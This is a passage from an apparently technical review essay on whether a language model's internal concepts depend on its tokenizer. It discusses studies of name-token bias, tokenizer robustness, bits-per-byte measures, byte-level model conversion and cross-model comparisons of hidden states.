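The experiment is instead evidence about whether a model has a core that works only with concepts. If it does, the model should have discarded a number's written form before judging the number's size. Marjieh and colleagues probed layer 25 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the end of the prompt, and could recover both numerical distance and edit distance, though edit distance less accurately. GPT-4o chose the right test tube nearly every time, which suggests that a capable model can keep written form from affecting a decision even when it affects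 similarity ratings.

### First names with one token or several

First names are a useful test because the answer to many questions shouldn't depend on the person's name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) used multiple-choice questions about social situations and changed only the name. For each name, it recorded how often a model chose wrong answers containing particular words. BERT, an early language model, associated "Nichelle" more strongly with "violent" and "Nancy" more strongly with "quiet".

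Race, gender and the number of tokens each explained part of the difference. Even among names from the same racial group and gender, a simple classifier that saw only a name's pattern of errors could usually distinguish one-token names from those split into several tokens. Its accuracy was close to 100% in most comparisons, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the model treated the names alike. The effect was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. But common names are more likely to have their own token, so the apparent effect of token count may partly reflect how often a name appeared in the model's training data.

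Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, returned to the question with newer models and more closely matched names. Their example is "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which a tokenizer may split into "Emi" + "lee". They paired 200 one-token names with 200 names of two or three tokens. The names in each pair had the same racial and gender associations and were similar in length and in frequency among Florida voters.

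They then put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and loans. Before the model answered, they converted a hidden state in an intermediate layer into probabilities for a set of adjectives, and calculated a score:

S = Σ P(a) × w(a).

P(a) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is a weight between −5 and 5 for how strongly the adjective expresses the relevant quality. For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" about 0.9 and "lacking" about −3.1.

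Averaged over three models, one-token names scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for loans. A higher medical score meant that words like "worried" and "ill" were more probable, so it was not a favourable judgement. Most of the effect came from Qwen3 4B, where the differences ranged from 0.154 to 0.366. In Llama 3.1 8B they were only 0.002 to 0.026, and in Ministral 3 3B the difference for loans was negative.

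This evidence comes from the middle of the model, where the core is supposed to be. But by the last layer, just before the output, the difference for fellowships had shrunk and those for hiring and medical concern had changed sign. When Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the hidden states of names along the directions they had measured, the model's later choices changed. This shows that those directions can affect a decision, but not that the naturally occurring differences are large enough to do so.

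They don't claim that tokenization is the cause. They could not observe the training text, and a name's frequency among Florida voters is only a rough guide to its frequency there, so one-token names may still have appeared more often in training. This is hard to rule out without a model trained with the same names split differently.

### Replies from defenders of the argument

The Chinese results may depend partly on rare characters, which would give some support to the view that token quirks are peripheral. GPT-4o splits only 57% of the characters in Haslett's source, mostly the rarer ones, and the token effect in the first experiment was smaller for GPT-4, whose test items were more common. But rare words are where a concept is most likely to depend on the tokens, because the model has little else to learn from. Split words in general are not unusual either. In all of Haslett and Cai's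 languages except English, most words in their sample had more than one token, even though the sample came from the 50,000 most frequent words.

Another reply is that most of this evidence consists of answers to prompts. A model might have a sound concept of a camel, and a shared token might still influence its rating at a later stage, especially since some attention heads in late layers read individual tokens. The evidence from hidden states doesn't exclude this, because the layer 12 measure includes the shared tokens and the study of names can't separate the effect of tokens from that of familiarity. But similarity judgements are one of the main ways to find out what concepts a person or a model has, so if distorted judgements never count as evidence of distorted concepts, it's unclear what evidence would.

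The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 from 2024. The 2026 studies used some newer models, but none tested the leading models of late 2026. Those may well be less easily misled, as GPT-4o was with the test tubes. Larger vocabularies alone might not help, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o recognised radicals poorly even in one-token characters.

Haslett accepts that context would reduce the effect, because a sentence about a desert caravan gives a model far more information about camels than a token does. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) tested whether badly split words in ordinary text led four models to make more errors on seven tasks, including answering questions and writing code. In one example, a small Phi model failed to recognize that one sentence about ostriches followed from another when the wording included "bury", which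 its tokenizer splits, but succeeded when "hide" replaced it.

Pawar and colleagues found a significant link between a plain count of split words and errors in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and in 17 when they used their best measure. That measure also depends on how unexpected the tokens are in context, so it partly reflects how surprising the words themselves are. They call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors and say they have established only a correlation.

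Haslett leaves open whether the tokens affect a model each time it reads a word or affected what it learned about the word during training. Splitting the word differently could help to distinguish these possibilities. If researchers gave Llama 3 "entrons" with "ons" as its last token, like the other four verbs, and the model no longer picked it out, the tokens in the prompt would be responsible. If the model still picked it out, the difference would probably be part of what it had learned about the word. In that case, as in the toy example of two unrelated words that share a trace, even a model that gave the same answer for every split could have a distorted concept.

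## Whether models trained with different tokenizers learn the same concepts

The claim of independence is that a model would have learned the same concepts if it had been trained with a different tokenizer. Splitting a prompt differently can't test this, because it changes the input to a trained model but not what the model learned. A test needs at least two models, ideally differing only in their tokenizers. Several groups have now trained such models, but they have mostly compared the models' scores rather than their concepts.

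### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. The models had the same architecture, with about 1 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, and the same starting values. They learned from the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. Because the vocabularies differed, the researchers merged all 14 into one, drew a random starting vector for every entry, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. A token that two tokenizers share therefore began as the same vector in both models.

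The test consisted of easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and versions of them that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. Some had typing errors or missing accents, for example, and some were in Turkish typed on an English keyboard. Robustness was measured by the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions.

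The average drop across all 14 models was 0.24. The table shows six of them:

| Tokenizer | Accuracy, clean questions | Relative drop, altered questions | Text read in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.17 | 216 GB |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 80% | 0.22 | 100 GB |
| XGLM | 86% | 0.22 | 477 GB |
| Llama 3.2 | 87% | 0.26 | 452 GB |
| Qwen 3 | 88% | 0.26 | 411 GB |
| Tekken | 85% | 0.27 | 437 GB |

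A typing error changes only a few of the bytes the ByT5 model reads, but it can change every subword token in a phrase. When a space is misplaced in the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count"), the Llama tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was built from English text alone, but the tokenizer looks ahead before choosing a split and uses the same token for "hello" with or without a space before it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes the model robust, because the model sees each word in fewer forms.

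The relative drop makes models that start from a lower score look better. TokenMonster's accuracy on altered questions is roughly 0.76 × 0.83 ≈ 0.63, and Qwen 3's is roughly 0.88 × 0.74 ≈ 0.65, though the two averages used in these estimates weight the questions differently. The TokenMonster model lost less, but it probably didn't answer more of the altered questions correctly. The drop also varies by chance. Three models with the Llama tokenizer and different random starting values had drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so ByT5's 0.22 is only just outside that range.

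The models also read different amounts of text, which could have affected their robustness. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a ByT5 token is one byte, while a token in most other vocabularies covers several, so the ByT5 model read less than a quarter as much text as the XGLM model. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on identical text, with the tokenizers of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Comma. The drops ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the same tokenizers in the main experiment. The researchers conclude that the amount of text doesn't explain robustness. That is reasonable for these four tokenizers, but the check left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models had read the least text and so were the most likely to be affected.

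Questions about capitals and the number of days in a week reveal little about how a model represents meanings. Analogies reveal more, and *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) includes an English analogy test for the same 14 models. Twelve of them scored between 75% and 82%, where guessing would give 25%. ByT5 was among them, at 78%, despite being trained on so little text. TokenMonster scored 70% and mBERT only 36%. Since mBERT had answered 93% of the easy English questions correctly, the format of the analogy test may explain its low score.

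*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) found that the tokenizer made little difference in English. The researchers trained models with six tokenizers on the same English text, at about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger models' average scores on reasoning tests all fell between 54.7 and 56.3. The differences were much larger after the researchers trained the models to translate. A small model with a multilingual tokenizer had an average error score of 8.7, compared with 9.6 for a large model with GPT-2's tokenizer.

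### How well the models predict text

Test scores are coarse, so many researchers compare models by how well they predict text. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, did this on the largest scale so far, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Their main models had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on 9.2 billion tokens of text in 31 languages, along with mathematics and code. The measure was bits per byte:

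BPB = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(t),

where B is the number of bytes in the text and p(t) is the probability the model gave to each token t that occurred. Lower is better.

In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer affected this score more than changing the random starting values did. The same was true of accuracy on a grammar test in 21 of 24 languages. But the best tokenizer varied by language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. The average agreement between two languages' rankings was 0.418, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so for any two tokenizers, both rankings placed the same one higher about 71% of the time.

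The choice of tokenizer mattered most for languages that made up a small share of the models' training text (a correlation of −0.52 between that share and the spread of scores). This fits the suspicion that tokens influence a model most when it has little else to learn from. However, giving these languages a larger share of the tokenizer's own training text made the models' predictions in them worse.

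Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, argue that bits per byte is a less neutral measure than most researchers assume. They consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. If V is the size of the vocabulary, its score is

BPB = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V.

An untrained model with 256 single-byte tokens scores 1 × 8 = 8, while an untrained model with 32,768 tokens that cover four bytes each on average scores ¼ × 15 = 3.75. On real English text, untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. A better measure can't remove the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can do all three of these things: give its best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions the same score, and rate all untrained models as equal.

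They then compared bits per byte with test scores in trained models that used 85 different tokenizers. If better prediction meant better performance, the two should have had a strong negative correlation. The correlations were +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematics. Random variation between training runs may have weakened these correlations, but the grammar scores were the least noisy and had the weakest correlation.

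Part of the explanation is that the number of bits a model needs to predict the answer to a multiple-choice question depends both on how likely it is to give one of the listed options at all and on how likely it is to choose the right one among them. Only the second affects accuracy. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first. The differences that Meister and colleagues found are therefore real differences in predicting text, but they don't show that the models differ in what they know, let alone in their concepts.

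Comparing whole tokenizers also leaves it unclear what a single token contributes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci et al., 2025) estimates how having its own token changes the probability a model assigns to a string such as "hello". The method uses the cutoff in a tokenizer's vocabulary, which is built one entry at a time until it reaches a set size. The last strings to get a token and the first to miss out are nearly equally common, so which side of the cutoff they fall on is close to arbitrary. A sudden change in probability at the cutoff can therefore be attributed to having a token.

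In models with 850 million parameters, the change was about 1 nat, which means that a string with its own token was about 2.7 (e¹) times as probable as it would have been if the model had to spell it with smaller tokens. This is good causal evidence that the vocabulary affects what a model predicts, at least for strings near the cutoff. It doesn't show whether the model has learned less about the split string or is only worse at producing it, because a model that writes a word in two steps can make an error at either one, even if it represents the word well.

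### Converting a trained model to bytes

Another approach is to change the tokenizer of a trained model and test what still works. If the middle layers operate on concepts, they should keep working once new layers at both ends have learned to supply the right input and read the output.

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (*Bolmo*, 2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to read and write bytes. A small new network reads the bytes and gathers them into groups, Olmo's original layers process the groups, and a second small network turns the results into bytes. They first froze the original layers and trained only the new parts to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. They then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of a typical training budget.

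The model kept most of its ability. Its average score fell from 66.3% to 65.5% on multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects, and from 55.3% to 48.9% in mathematics. On questions about characters, it rose from 56.0% to 75.1%, helped by extra training on such questions. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to continued training in general, since Olmo 3 also scored lower after further training on the same data with its old tokenizer.

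These scores were measured after the second stage, which also changed the middle layers, so they don't show how well the frozen layers worked. In a separate, more informative experiment, Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the original Olmo 3 weights, and added the difference to the middle layers of the byte model. The byte model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, close to the 66.9% scored by the instruction-trained Olmo 3. The middle layers must still have worked much as they did in Olmo 3, or a change made for that model would not have helped the byte model.

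This shows that the middle layers are reusable, which supports the idea of a core. It is much weaker evidence that the core is independent of the tokenizer, because the middle layers still receive nearly the same input as before. The new network divides the bytes at almost exactly the same points as the old tokenizer would, and it still uses the old token embeddings as part of its input.

They also originally learned their concepts from subword tokens, so they would have kept any distortion those tokens caused.

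Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, made a more drastic change to Qwen3.8-27B. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and did not group the bytes, so every layer now has to process each byte separately. They started from the original weights but retrained all the language layers, on about 7 GB of text. The table compares accuracy before and after the conversion, without written reasoning:

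| Test | Subwords | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4% | 78.1% |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Manipulating English letters and words (CUTE) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| Counting the strokes in a Chinese character | 63.0% | 47.0% |
| Finding a Chinese character that sounds the same | 96.5% | 57.5% |

The model predicted English about as well as before within the first 100 steps of retraining, but Chinese took nearly all of the retraining to recover. Partway through, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 12 technical terms, such as "hash table". It got 11 right when asked about the terms in English and required to answer in Chinese, but none when asked only for their Chinese names. By a later check it could name all 12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the concepts but lost the link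 between them and the Chinese words.

A defender of the argument would predict this, although 12 terms are very few. The lasting losses also partly fit the argument, because a character's pronunciation and strokes are facts about its form, and the model may have stored some of them in the embeddings that the conversion deleted. The lower score on Chinese exams is harder to explain this way. Because the retraining changed every layer, success afterward can't show that the middle layers were already independent of the tokens before it.

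Converting a model to read bytes could also help show whether an effect like GPT-4's tendency to single out "entrons" among French verbs ending in "-ons" comes from the tokens in the prompt or from training. The converted model would receive the same final bytes for all of these verbs. If researchers found a similar effect in an open model and it persisted after conversion, it would have to come from what the model had learned with its old tokenizer.

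### Comparing hidden states across models

Two models can give the same answers and still have different concepts. For example, a model in which two unrelated words share a trace, as in the toy example, could name the capital of France correctly. To find such differences, researchers have to compare the models' hidden states, or at least their judgements of similarity.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, compared hidden states in models that differed only in how they tokenized numbers. They trained small four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers, and varied the tokens for the question and the answer separately. All numbers were written backwards, so that a model could work out the units first. Before each model began its answer, linear probes tried to read the digits of the result from its hidden state. The accuracies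 below are averages for the five best models of each kind:

| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Correct sums | Digits the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three, by the last layer |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, by the last layer |

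What the models had worked out at this point depended on the tokens they had to write, not the tokens they had read. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. A model that writes one digit at a time gains nothing from working out the later digits at this position, while a model that writes the whole number in one token needs all three digits at once. They also say that the input tokens have little effect on performance. This is less convincing, because models that wrote whole numbers solved 98.9% of sums when they read digits and 85.3% when they read whole numbers.

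So the output end of the tokenizer can affect computation well inside a model. But this experiment shows a difference in when a model computes a result, and both kinds of model might represent the size of a number in the same way. Dang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Altıntaş and colleagues, found that ByT5, which reads bytes, needs more layers to encode the structure of words than mT5, which has the same architecture and training data but reads subwords. This difference in where the information forms also tells us little about what the models finally learn.

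Other researchers have compared the hidden states of well-known models, which differ in much more than their tokenizers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for example, measured how similarly models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was near zero at the embeddings, which the paper attributes to the different vocabularies, and emerged in the middle layers. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained ones, so much of the similarity may come from the shared architecture. The similarity therefore can't be taken as a sign of shared concepts, even though the pattern fits the idea that only the outer layers depend on tokens.

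In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) found that different models' hidden states broadly match on which sentences are very different, but hardly at all on which of several similar sentences are closest. For each of 16 models, they calculated how far apart every pair of sentences was in the hidden states, then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but fell to about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's nearest neighbours.

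If tokens distort concepts, the distortion is likely to show up among near neighbours, as it did in the toy example. Wu and Khosla's result is consistent with such an effect but doesn't show that tokens caused the disagreement, since the models also differed in their training text, size and design. Their tokenizers may not have been very different either. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the vocabularies of several model families, ignoring marks such as those for a leading space, and found that they often overlapped by more than 60%. Two models could therefore agree because their tokenizers shared many tokens.

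Few studies have measured whether the tokenizer alone changes a model's concepts. The 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues released would allow a direct test. Researchers could collect pairs of words that share a token in one tokenizer but not in another, and pairs for which the reverse is true, then compare the hidden states at the end of each word in the models trained with those two tokenizers. Because the words' meanings and spellings are the same for both models, the tokenizer would be the likely cause if each model represented its own token-sharing pairs as more alike than the other model did. Comparing the three models that differ only in their starting values would show how large a difference to expect by chance.
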